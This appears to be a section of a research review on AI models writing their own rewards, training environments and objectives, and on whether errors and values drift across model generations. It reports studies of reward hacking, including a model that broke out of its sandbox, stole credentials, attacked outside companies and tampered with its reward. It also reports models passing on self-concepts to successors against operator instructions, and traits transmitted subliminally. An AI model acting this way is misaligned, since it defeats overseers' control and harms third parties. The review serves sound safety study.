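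A written objective at least gives people something specific to dispute. Anyone reading Gemini Pro's reward for the two age groups can see 14 for the youngest and 10 for the oldest, and ask why. For this reason, *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how language models judge answers, recommends that developers state which qualities a judge should put first and how it should resolve conflicts between them.

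Training a model may not produce the trade-off described by the weights in its objective. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an attempt to steer language models by giving one of three quality measures three times the weight of the others. The attempt failed completely with a Llama model and worked only partly with a Qwen model. People need to check the trained system's behaviour as well as those weights.

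A larger concern is that many organisations may use the same few models to write reward functions and objectives. If one of those models interprets "older" oddly, the error could affect every project that uses it and leaves the word undefined, not just one project, as an engineer's mistake would.

Something similar has happened with a harmless choice in programming. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to machine-learning competitions. Many set a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes results repeatable. Among these, the share using 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026. The programs' overall approaches did not become more alike over the same period. Burtch's explanation is that programmers still chose the approach themselves but left details such as the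 seed to the AI. If that is right, reward weights may also converge when people state the goal and leave the numbers to the model. However, Burtch didn't study reward functions, and competitions give people a reason to choose different approaches.

The defaults also depend on which model an organisation starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama differ from those built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, in how they value agency (roughly, personal achievement and independence) and communion (ties to other people). The underlying language models differ in the same way before any reward training.

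In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics exaggerate the danger of everyone relying on one algorithm. Their main example is hiring. With a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without work as a variety of algorithms would, and a candidate who comes second at one firm may be the next firm's first choice. A single algorithm can also make discrimination easier to find and correct.

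The point about second choices doesn't apply well to health calls. If one programme passes over a mother, she usually can't apply to another. If every programme's reward has the same bias, they may all pass over mothers like her, even though the total number of calls stays the same.

Hedden and Raghavan are more concerned about losing varied information, since different algorithms make different mistakes. They suggest that combining several algorithms into one could solve this, if it proves practical. Li, Zhao and colleagues similarly merged drafts from several models for RubricHub. But merging helps only where the models' biases differ, and in Mitic and colleagues' tests GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek all moved away from autonomy.

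## Systems in which models write the tasks, the scoring and the next round of changes

In most of the systems described so far, people controlled the tasks, the test of success and the training method. Some newer systems give part of this control to models as well. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on tasks that the model writes for itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let an agent rewrite the procedure it uses to improve. The table sorts these systems by how much the model does.

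| What the model does | Example | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a reward once | A first draft without revision | The task, the test of success, the simulator, the training method |
| Revises the reward after seeing results | Eureka | The same, including the fitness function *F* that picks the winner |
| Writes whole training environments, with their scoring | A pool of text games written in advance by GPT-5.5 | The prompts, the automatic checks, the training method |
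| Trains on what it writes | SPADE | The prompts, the source documents, the rule for rewarding the writer, the training method |
| Changes the procedure by which it improves | Hyperagents | The tasks, the way they are scored, the underlying language model |

*Recursive specification* means that a model trained on a model-written objective helps to write the next one. The fourth row is the first to meet this definition. In Eureka, GPT-4 is given the results of its earlier rewards but is never trained on them, so Eureka does not qualify. EvoRubrics belongs with SPADE because its rubric writer and answering model share a base model and train together.

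### Writing the whole environment

A training environment is a program that contains a task, the rules for what happens after each action, and the scoring. Liu and colleagues give a small example based on the word game Wordle. One function picks a hidden five-letter word and explains the game. A second function takes a guess, returns feedback on each letter, and gives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. After six wrong guesses the game ends with no reward.

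Whoever writes this program decides both what the trained system can do and what earns points, so there is more to get wrong than in a reward function. In some of Liu and colleagues' environments, the trained system carries out a user's instructions with software tools, and the program checks after each tool call whether the current instruction is done. Their prompt for the writer model lists many ways such checks fail. Suppose the instruction is to confirm that a phone line is active, and the check is whether the line's status is "active". The line starts out active, so the system passes by calling any tool. In another case, the program stores orders as a list of records, but the check looks for the bare word "laptop" in that list, so it can never succeed and the system cannot get past that instruction.

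Automatic tests catch some of these faults. A program starts every environment, resets it and tries a few actions. For the tool environments, a program also runs each success check on the starting state, and a language model screens out impossible instructions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) surveyed this kind of work in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* and concluded that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring whether a set of environments is varied, complex or realistic enough.

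A model can write environments for another system without learning anything itself. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a fixed pool of text games and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on them. The smaller model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 53.0. The gains peaked less than halfway through training and then shrank, probably because the games stayed the same while the model improved.

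### A model that grades its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, published in 2024 by Yuan and colleagues, mostly at Meta, described an early system that trained on its own judgments. The model, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, wrote new prompts, answered each one several times, and graded its own answers out of 5. The best and worst answers to each prompt became training data for the next version, which then did the grading. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard benchmark rose from about 10% to 20%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and the language model that judged the benchmark may have favoured long answers.

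The researchers wrote the criteria for the five points, which the model applied to itself and which stayed the same throughout. Liu and colleagues also class the method as one that relies on starting data selected by people.

### SPADE: a model that designs its own training

In SPADE, one language model writes environments as the designer and tries to solve them as the player. Both roles use the same weights, so training for one changes the other. In the main experiments, the environments were text games. Every four training steps, the model wrote 24 new games, eight for each of three skills, such as logical deduction or optimisation. For each game, it read a document from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts and saw some earlier games that had worked well.

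The player's reward is whatever the game's own code gives it. The designer needs a different reward, because a designer paid for the player's failures would write impossible games, and one paid for its successes would write trivial ones. SPADE's answer is to have the designer write a hint for each game, which may describe a strategy but must not give the answer away. The player tries the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the program computes

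gap = average score with the hint − average score without it.

The gap is near zero if the player has already mastered the game, because it does well with or without help, and also if the game is impossible, because it fails in both cases. A large gap means that the player can't yet solve the game alone but is close enough to benefit from help.

The hint gap gives SPADE its main idea, but it makes up less than half of the designer's actual reward. The rest depends on how often the player wins without the hint:

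reward = 0.4 × (gap / 0.15, limited to between 0 and 1) + 0.6 × difficulty score.

The difficulty score is 1 if the player wins between 40% and 60% of the time, and it falls steadily to 0 at 25 percentage points outside that band. The next table applies these settings to one invented game and the two games that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate large gaps. The average score without the hint serves as the win rate.

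| Game | Score without hint | Score with hint | From the gap | From difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First illustrated game | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Second illustrated game | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Invented game with a useless hint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first game has the largest possible gap but still earns less than a game whose hint has no effect. In practice, the program measures the win rate over the next four training steps, so the first game would have earned more if the player had learned to win it in that time. The researchers still chose the most important target, a win rate of about one half.

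Results with smaller models also suggest that the hint gap isn't essential. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the average gap was below zero for long stretches, so the hints often made the player worse, but the models still gained 5.2 and 5.7 points on the eight benchmarks. With the 30-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues replaced the designer's reward with one based on how far the player's success on a game departs from its recent average. The model reached 55.9, compared with 58.3 with the usual reward.

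### What SPADE's gains depend on

The table gives the 30-billion-parameter model's average on the eight benchmarks after training on different sets of games.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Environments written by people | 53.0 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
| SPADE without source documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE with two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
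| SPADE without memory or training for the designer | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

For SPADE and its weakened versions, Liu and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, which slightly inflates their results. About four-fifths of the full system's gain comes from four tests of short generated puzzles, which are fairly similar to the games. Scores on competition mathematics rose by only about one point. Still, the model gained nearly three times as much from games it designed itself as from environments that people built by hand.

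Two of the most important inputs, the source documents and the list of six skills, came from people. Without the documents, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row late in training. By a standard measure of variety, 100 of its games were equivalent to about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had the documents. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ivison with a similar result, in which rewarding a task writer for variety failed because the writer learned to exploit the measure, while outside documents worked for longer. Cutting the researchers' list of skills from six to two removed more than half of the gain.

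The designer learned to give away less in its physics games. The share that printed the key formula in their opening text fell from 25% to 5% over the run, although the prompt stayed the same. Liu and colleagues see this as the designer making its games harder. But the designer also writes the hints, so it could also have moved information from the game into the hint, which would widen the gap between play with and without the hint but not make the game a better lesson. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, play settles down only when the player does as well as it can without hints on every game. The proof treats the hints as fixed, so it doesn't rule out the designer moving information into them.

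The designer's reward does not depend directly on whether a game scores answers correctly. A badly wrong answer key usually makes a game impossible to win, so the designer earns little for it. But if a game accepts some wrong answers and the player wins about half the time, the designer earns the full difficulty score and the player learns to give wrong answers.

### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

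SPADE's training method never changes, but Zhang and colleagues built an agent, called a hyperagent, that can edit much of the procedure that produces its next version. A hyperagent is a program with two parts. The *task agent* does a job, such as writing a reward function, and the *meta agent* edits the whole program, including its own code. At first, the task agent makes a single call to a language model, and the meta agent's main instruction is one line telling it to modify any part of the code.

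The researchers' software tests each new version on a set of tasks and saves it in an archive. To decide which saved version should produce the next one, it gives each version the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*s* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *s* is the version's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores, and *n* is the number of working versions it has already produced. For example, a version that scores exactly *m* and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. One that scores 0.1 higher but has three offspring gets 0.18, so the search spends time on versions it has not yet explored.

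One of the jobs was to write rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for walking forward at a set speed. For the final test, it instead had to write rewards for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. Each reward function was used to train a new robot policy, and the score measured how well the trained robot met that aim. The researchers chose the aim and the measure, and the agent could not change either. The median score over five searches rose from 0.060 for the starting agent to 0.372 for the best agents found.

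Most of this rise came from learning to write reward functions that work at all. The starting agent's code usually failed to run or trained nothing useful. A one-line reward equal to the height of the torso scores 0.348, because the robot learns to stand as tall as it can, so more than nine-tenths of the improvement only brought the agent up to the score of the most obvious reward. To beat 0.348, the robot has to jump, which can mean lowering its torso first. The best agents nearly always wrote rewards that led to jumping, which added little to the score but was a real improvement in reward design.

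Agents whose meta agent could not change reached 0.213. Zhang and colleagues also adapted an earlier self-editing system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, to these jobs by hand. It reached 0.348, which is not a statistically significant difference from 0.372. On this task, editing the improvement procedure did about as well as having people customise it.

The best evidence that the procedure itself improved comes from a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, which is the kind of work a verifier does when it supplies rewards. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had developed on robot rewards and paper reviewing and allowed 50 edits. Grading accuracy rose from 0 to 0.62 when they transferred only the meta agent, rose to 0.10 when they transferred only the task agent, and stayed at 0 when they transferred neither. The starting score of 0 exaggerates the improvement, because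 the untrained grader gave its grades in the wrong format. But the transferred meta agents could fix this and build a working grader, which the original meta agent mostly could not do. The transferred meta agents had added tools to their own code, including a record of past scores and notes on which changes had helped.

Starting from a human-written grader, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. A model that improves graders could affect later training even if it never writes a reward.

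The weights of the language model inside the hyperagent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the robot experiments, did not change. The improvements are in code and notes, which people can read, whereas what SPADE's designer learned is in its weights. The hyperagent is not an example of recursive specification in the strict sense, because no model trains on the rewards and then writes the next ones, even though the agent controls more of the process.

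Zhang and colleagues did not let the agent change the scoring, the tasks or the choice of language model, partly to prevent it from gaming its own evaluation. They acknowledge that an agent can still learn to exploit the scores it sees during the search. In an early experiment, they let the agent edit the rule for choosing which version to build on. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the agent's rules beat random choice but did not match the hand-designed rule.

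### Using predictions in place of experiments

A more direct route to self-improvement is to train a model to suggest better ways of training language models. The natural reward is the result of trying each suggestion, but this costs too much. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical training run would need to test 25,600 suggestions at about 45 GPU-hours each, costing over $16 million in total.

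Lin and colleagues used a second language model to predict how much each suggestion would help, based on the results of 100 real experiments, and used these predictions as the reward. The model in training learned to make suggestions that the predictor overrated. When the predictor had only its original results, its rankings eventually became worse than random. The researchers fixed this by periodically running some of the top-rated suggestions and giving the predictor the real results.

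With this correction, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's suggestions for standard language models reduced prediction error by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.0062 for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, which had 300 experimental records to consult. The Qwen model won only 51.7% of head-to-head comparisons, so its higher average must come from winning by more than it lost. People again chose the measure of success, which was prediction error on text the trained model had not seen. When models write rewards for qualities that are harder to measure, there is no equally clear result to use for correcting a predictor.

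### What the AI companies report

Anthropic has used agents on a research problem that is itself about supplying objectives. The problem is whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model's own performance sets a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers sets a ceiling. Researchers measure a method by the share of the gap it recovers:

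(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. Claude-powered agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

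People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role that people played, but that role is large in this kind of work because the rubric defined which results counted as progress. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, possibly because the agents found methods suited more to the test set-up than to the general problem.

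Agents did much worse on a test without such a clear score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and when automatic reviews pointed out problems, they mostly added caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

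Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced regular figures on how much of the company's AI research its models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. The company based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The 26% figure is an overall average, so it doesn't show how much of the work on rewards and graders Claude leads.

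OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise may come from researchers handing over different tasks.

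Success varied widely by type of task. OpenAI's agents, working alone, completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run. They completed 29% of the jobs that involved building environments to train and evaluate models, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That rate was among the lowest published, and these environments shape what later models learn.

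A low success rate does less harm when a program can detect the failures. SPADE makes up to five attempts at each environment and discards those that fail its tests. If each attempt had a 29% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 82%. A person or program would still have to identify the successful attempt, and checking only that the code runs, as most of HARBOR's gates do, is not enough.

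People also still decide most of what the agents work on. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers set the priorities and assessed the results, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training, the stage in which developers usually apply rewards and rubrics, credited people with every idea they named for both models. One researcher OpenAI interviewed had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

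## Whether errors and values drift from one model generation to the next

Claude models drafted parts of the constitution that later Claude models train on, and OpenAI's agents build some of the environments that new models learn in. A fault in one of these objectives may do little harm the first time, but it could do more if the model trained on it writes the next objective, passes the fault on and adds another. *Value drift* is the cumulative change over several such rounds.

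Faults could pass from one generation to the next in four ways:

- **Copied mistakes.** A writer model that works from earlier text may keep its errors, like the one that copied the misspelling "immulcifiers" from a chemistry question into a rubric.
- **The writer's own preferences.** A model may write objectives that favour its own style or values, and training then strengthens these in the next model.
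- **Unstated traits.** Training data can pass on a trait that it never mentions.
- **Reward hacking.** A model that learns to cheat during training may begin to misbehave in other situations, which could include writing objectives.

Copied mistakes and the writer's preferences appear in the text of the objective, where a careful reader might find them, but unstated traits and the effects of reward hacking may not appear there. Keeping the text fixed doesn't rule out drift. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that a biased evaluator can distort which updates survive even if its criteria never change.

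### A simple model of accumulating error

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Let *e*(*t*) be the distance, in points, between the objective after round *t* and what people want. Before each new round, a check against a fixed human-written text removes a share *a* of the existing error. The new round of writing then adds *d* points:

*e*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *a*)*e*(*t*) + *d*.

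If *d* is 2 and nobody checks, the error reaches 40 points after 20 rounds. If a check removes a quarter of the error each round, the error settles at *d*/*a* = 8 points, where each check removes as much as each round adds. The last column of the table shows the case where the check can't detect half of the new error.

| Rounds | No check | Check removes 25% | Check removes 25% but misses half of the new error |
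|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 8.0 | 24.0 |

In the last column, the visible part of the error settles at 4 points while the invisible part grows by 1 point every round. This is the danger when the writer and the checker share a blind spot, for example because both are versions of the same model. The check appears to work because it keeps finding and fixing errors, but the total error keeps rising.

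The model also assumes that every round adds the same amount of error in the same direction. If the direction were random, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical total after 20 unchecked rounds would be about 9 points instead of 40. Another assumption is that existing errors don't cause new ones. If each round increased the existing error by 30% and the check removed 25%, the error would reach 66 points after 20 rounds and keep growing faster.

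Finally, the check must use a fixed reference. If each version drifts 2 points from the last, a developer who compares only consecutive versions sees a change of 2 points every time, even after the total drift reaches 40. For this reason, *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring self-improving systems, measures drift from the initial model.

### Training models on their own outputs

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows stronger when each model learns from its predecessor. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) Their seven traits included flattery, contempt for humanity, a superstitious optimism they called "lucky" and a mystical, gushing tone they called "bliss". They trained one copy of a model to show a single trait and had it write new examples. They then trained a fresh copy of the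 original model on those examples, and that copy wrote the examples for the next one.

GPT-4o-mini rated the trait's strength from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the rating was at least 15 points above the first model's in any cycle from the fourth on.

With chat examples, traits mostly faded or stayed level. When a trait did grow, small changes to the training could stop it. The lucky trait grew when the first model had 24 training examples and each later model had 30 or 40, but with 26 examples for the first model it nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues repeated one of the lucky runs ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seed, and the trait never grew. Flattery grew in five of ten repeats. When they also retrained the first model, none of the repeats reproduced the growth. More data made traits last longer, at least 20 cycles for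 bliss, but did not make them stronger.

The researchers also had models write free-form documents, to imitate how AI-written web pages enter later training data. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials (about 4%). In one of these, a misaligned version of Qwen3-32B became worse over the cycles when each model learned from 30 documents, but not when it learned from 50.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the chosen one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each cycle continued training the latest model, the lucky and bliss traits grew over a wide range of settings, sometimes to the top of the scale. The growth mostly vanished when each cycle started from a fresh copy of the original model. The one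 exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

The design of the preference experiment made the planted trait likely to grow, because each cycle rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original, and that trait is the main difference. Roe and colleagues intended this to represent users who always prefer the newest model, which is an extreme case. In terms of the error model, imitation seems to add little error in any consistent direction, while this kind of preference training adds some in every round. That error accumulates, though restarting discards most of it.

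Amplification also tended to damage the models. One model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis, which any developer would notice. The preference-trained models began writing very short sentences but stayed more coherent, so their drift would be harder to spot. The experiments used small datasets, single questions instead of conversations, two families of open models and only 12 test questions per trait. Companies train on far more data, and the result may not hold at that scale.

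*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) is the main evidence on the other side. In self-distillation, a model trains on its own outputs. The paper reports that aligned models became misaligned after training that started from their own safe outputs, and that the loss of safety could build up over successive rounds. This doesn't directly contradict Roe and colleagues, because they followed one trait they had planted, and such a test can miss the gradual loss of something else.

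*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values expressed by successive releases of GPT, Qwen and Llama became more concentrated, and that turning a base model into its chat version also shifted them. But developers deliberately changed a great deal between releases, so the findings don't show how much of the shift came from training on other models' output.

### Models rewriting their own instructions

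In the experiments above, models passed on examples. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, instead studied what happens when a model repeatedly rewrites its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and either saved it or declared that it had finished. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

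Six models each did three runs under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. One instruction told the model to make a better version of itself, another told it to make itself happier, and the third set no goal.

Whether a run stopped before the limit depended more on the model than on the instruction. The last three columns of the table come from a separate blind test on the runs about self-improvement. Each model answered its own test questions under the old and new prompts, and the same model, under the old prompt, then picked the better answer. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers changed places.

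| Model | Runs it ended itself, of 9 | Drafts rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 43.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

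GPT-4o kept rewriting its answers without any change the judge could detect, and GPT-5.1 more often made its answers worse. None of the models' 631 notes explaining their decisions mentioned that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. These results give little reason to let a model decide alone whether its revised objective is an improvement.

The stated values changed less than the wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, starting with the first saved prompt, and were still present in one GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions. No model wrote itself a goal of deception or seeking power. But in 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four groups of value words (for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) appeared in one version and was missing from a later one.

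Some of these losses came from compression. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This removed the words for helpfulness and uncertainty. Sonnet's own tests showed no loss of ability compared with a 50-word version, which is unsurprising because Sonnet had already been trained to be helpful. But a different model trained on those eight words would have much less guidance.

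Stroganov measured what the prompts contain, not how the models behave, and no model's weights changed during the experiment. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether values survive retraining, but they provide some evidence about the writer model's own preferences. Prompts from different runs of the same model shared more value words than prompts from different models (an average overlap of 0.59 against 0.48). For the five models Stroganov could test, each model's final prompts were closer to the values it had expressed before any rewriting than to any other model's. If the same happens with objectives, repeatedly rewritten text may eventually stop drifting from the original, but settle around the writer model's values rather than those of the people who gave the instructions.

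A model might also favour successors that resemble it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes test scenarios in which models had some influence over how a successor was trained. When the successor could share a model's idea of what it is, the model usually passed that idea on. About half the time, it made the successor a continuation of itself even though the operator had instructed otherwise. The successor's task objective was fixed in at least one scenario, so these test choices show a preference about successors rather than a habit of rewriting objectives.

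### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program removed any answer that contained anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

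Later experiments extended this to ordinary text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can pass to a student through accurate paraphrases of sentences on unrelated subjects, which a filter for suspicious content would not catch. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the original trait could miss part of the effect.

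The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns a small add-on to them, whose size depends on a setting called rank. Before training, their Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers about its favourite animal. After training on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the figure was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The rank 32 figure dropped to 12.9% when the researchers removed the model's usual system prompt before testing. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an add-on.

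These results make subliminal learning seem less threatening to companies that train all of a model's weights, but they don't settle the question. Cloud and colleagues found the strongest effects in OpenAI models, which they trained through a service whose method is not public, and Nief and colleagues could study only open models.

A system trained on a model-written objective may never see any text from the model that judges it, so the more relevant question is whether a trait can pass through scores. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write number sequences. A judge model was instructed to love a certain animal, and its only input was its choice of the better sequence. Training on these choices moved the student's preference toward the judge's animal, and in some cases a second round strengthened the effect.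 Both rounds used the same judge, so the experiment shows the effect of repeated exposure to one biased judge, not of a chain of judges that each influence the next.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same idea with GRPO, an algorithm common in rubric training. Small student models wrote lists of made-up words or numbers. A judge built from the same base model, but with a preference for a particular animal, scored each list by the probability it assigned to the list. Kim and Choi compared each student with a copy whose judge preferred a different animal. They planned 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and animal pair, and excluded two before training. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student reliably moved toward its judge's animal.

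The preference spread because a judge with a favourite animal gave slightly higher scores to lists with made-up words that shared letters with the animal's name, or with numbers of a certain size. Training made such lists more likely, and the same weight changes also made the animal's name more likely. The effects were small. Kim and Choi illustrate their scale with a shift that changes the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the successful cases the student's choice of animal hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced what their students wrote.

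A verifier could in principle do the same, and nobody would find the trait by reading the rubric. But these judges scored meaningless lists by probability, while a verifier decides whether a real answer meets a stated criterion, which gives a hidden preference fewer ways to affect the score. The experiments don't show whether ordinary rubric training transfers anything measurable.

### From cheating in training to wider misbehaviour

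Researchers have also tested whether learning to cheat changes how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it can. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's own training and then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They gave the models programming problems with deliberate loopholes. They described the loopholes to some models and told those models not to use them. They first trained others on about 70,000 invented documents describing such tricks.

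The models given the description learned to cheat under most settings. Of those that learned about the loopholes only from documents, the two Olmo models cheated and the two GPT-OSS models did not. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was uneven. In the four Olmo runs with documents, the rate of framing a colleague ranged from 15% to 65%, but the overall misalignment score was only 6% to 13%. In two of the four models, training on the documents had already raised that score before any cheating, so some of the change may come from learning about cheating rather than from cheating.

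A larger experiment at Anthropic produced more serious effects. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

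The same model appeared well behaved when a test had no obvious grader. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. A model like this seems unlikely to plant a flaw in an objective to help its successors, but if its drafts are graded, it might write whatever objective it expects to score well. This is an inference from its behaviour on other tasks, since the researchers did not report asking it to write an objective.

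A milder form of this attention to the grader appears in ordinary training. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. Anthropic wrote in its account of real security incidents involving its models that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, but expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. In the error model, a test that misses a fault does not reduce that fault at all, even if it greatly reduces others.

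### Would selection favour drift?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives an argument for drift that doesn't depend on copying mistakes. Natural selection needs variation, traits that persist from one generation to the next, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet these conditions because companies will run many different systems, copy the ones that perform well and drop the rest.

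Competition favours systems with weaker constraints, because they have more options. In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company replaces "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and its system outperforms a rival system that follows the stricter rule. If AI systems also develop new ones, people lose influence over what the next generation pursues. The number of generations matters more than the number of years, and software can go through generations very quickly.

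Roe and colleagues found that bias mostly doesn't grow when models train on each other's output. This counts against the simpler fear that any bias will keep growing under such training, but it is much weaker evidence against Hendrycks, whose argument requires something that keeps favouring the same trait. In the part of the study that did keep favouring the same traits, continual preference training, those traits grew.

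A simulation in *Interactive Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the competition that Hendrycks describes. Its agents plant, trade and expand, consult a written constitution at each decision, and revise it between rounds based on the results. Repeated revisions aimed at performance can weaken the principles that protect people, merge them with goals for growth, or replace them with more useful operating advice. The simulation shows how a text can drift under competitive pressure, but it is poor evidence of how fast real objectives would drift, because the economy is invented and the revisions change the agents' instructions, not their training.

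Selection can also work in people's favour, because whoever chooses between models can choose for honesty as well as performance if they can measure it. In nearly all the systems that write objectives, people still set the final measure of success. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on companies and governments giving up that role under competitive pressure, a prediction that none of these experiments tests.

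None of these studies trains a series of models in which each learns from an objective written by its predecessor. SPADE and EvoRubrics come closest, but only within a single training run, and they measure performance, not values. EvoRubrics performed poorly without physicians' rubrics, which may be an early sign of what happens when there is no fixed human reference.

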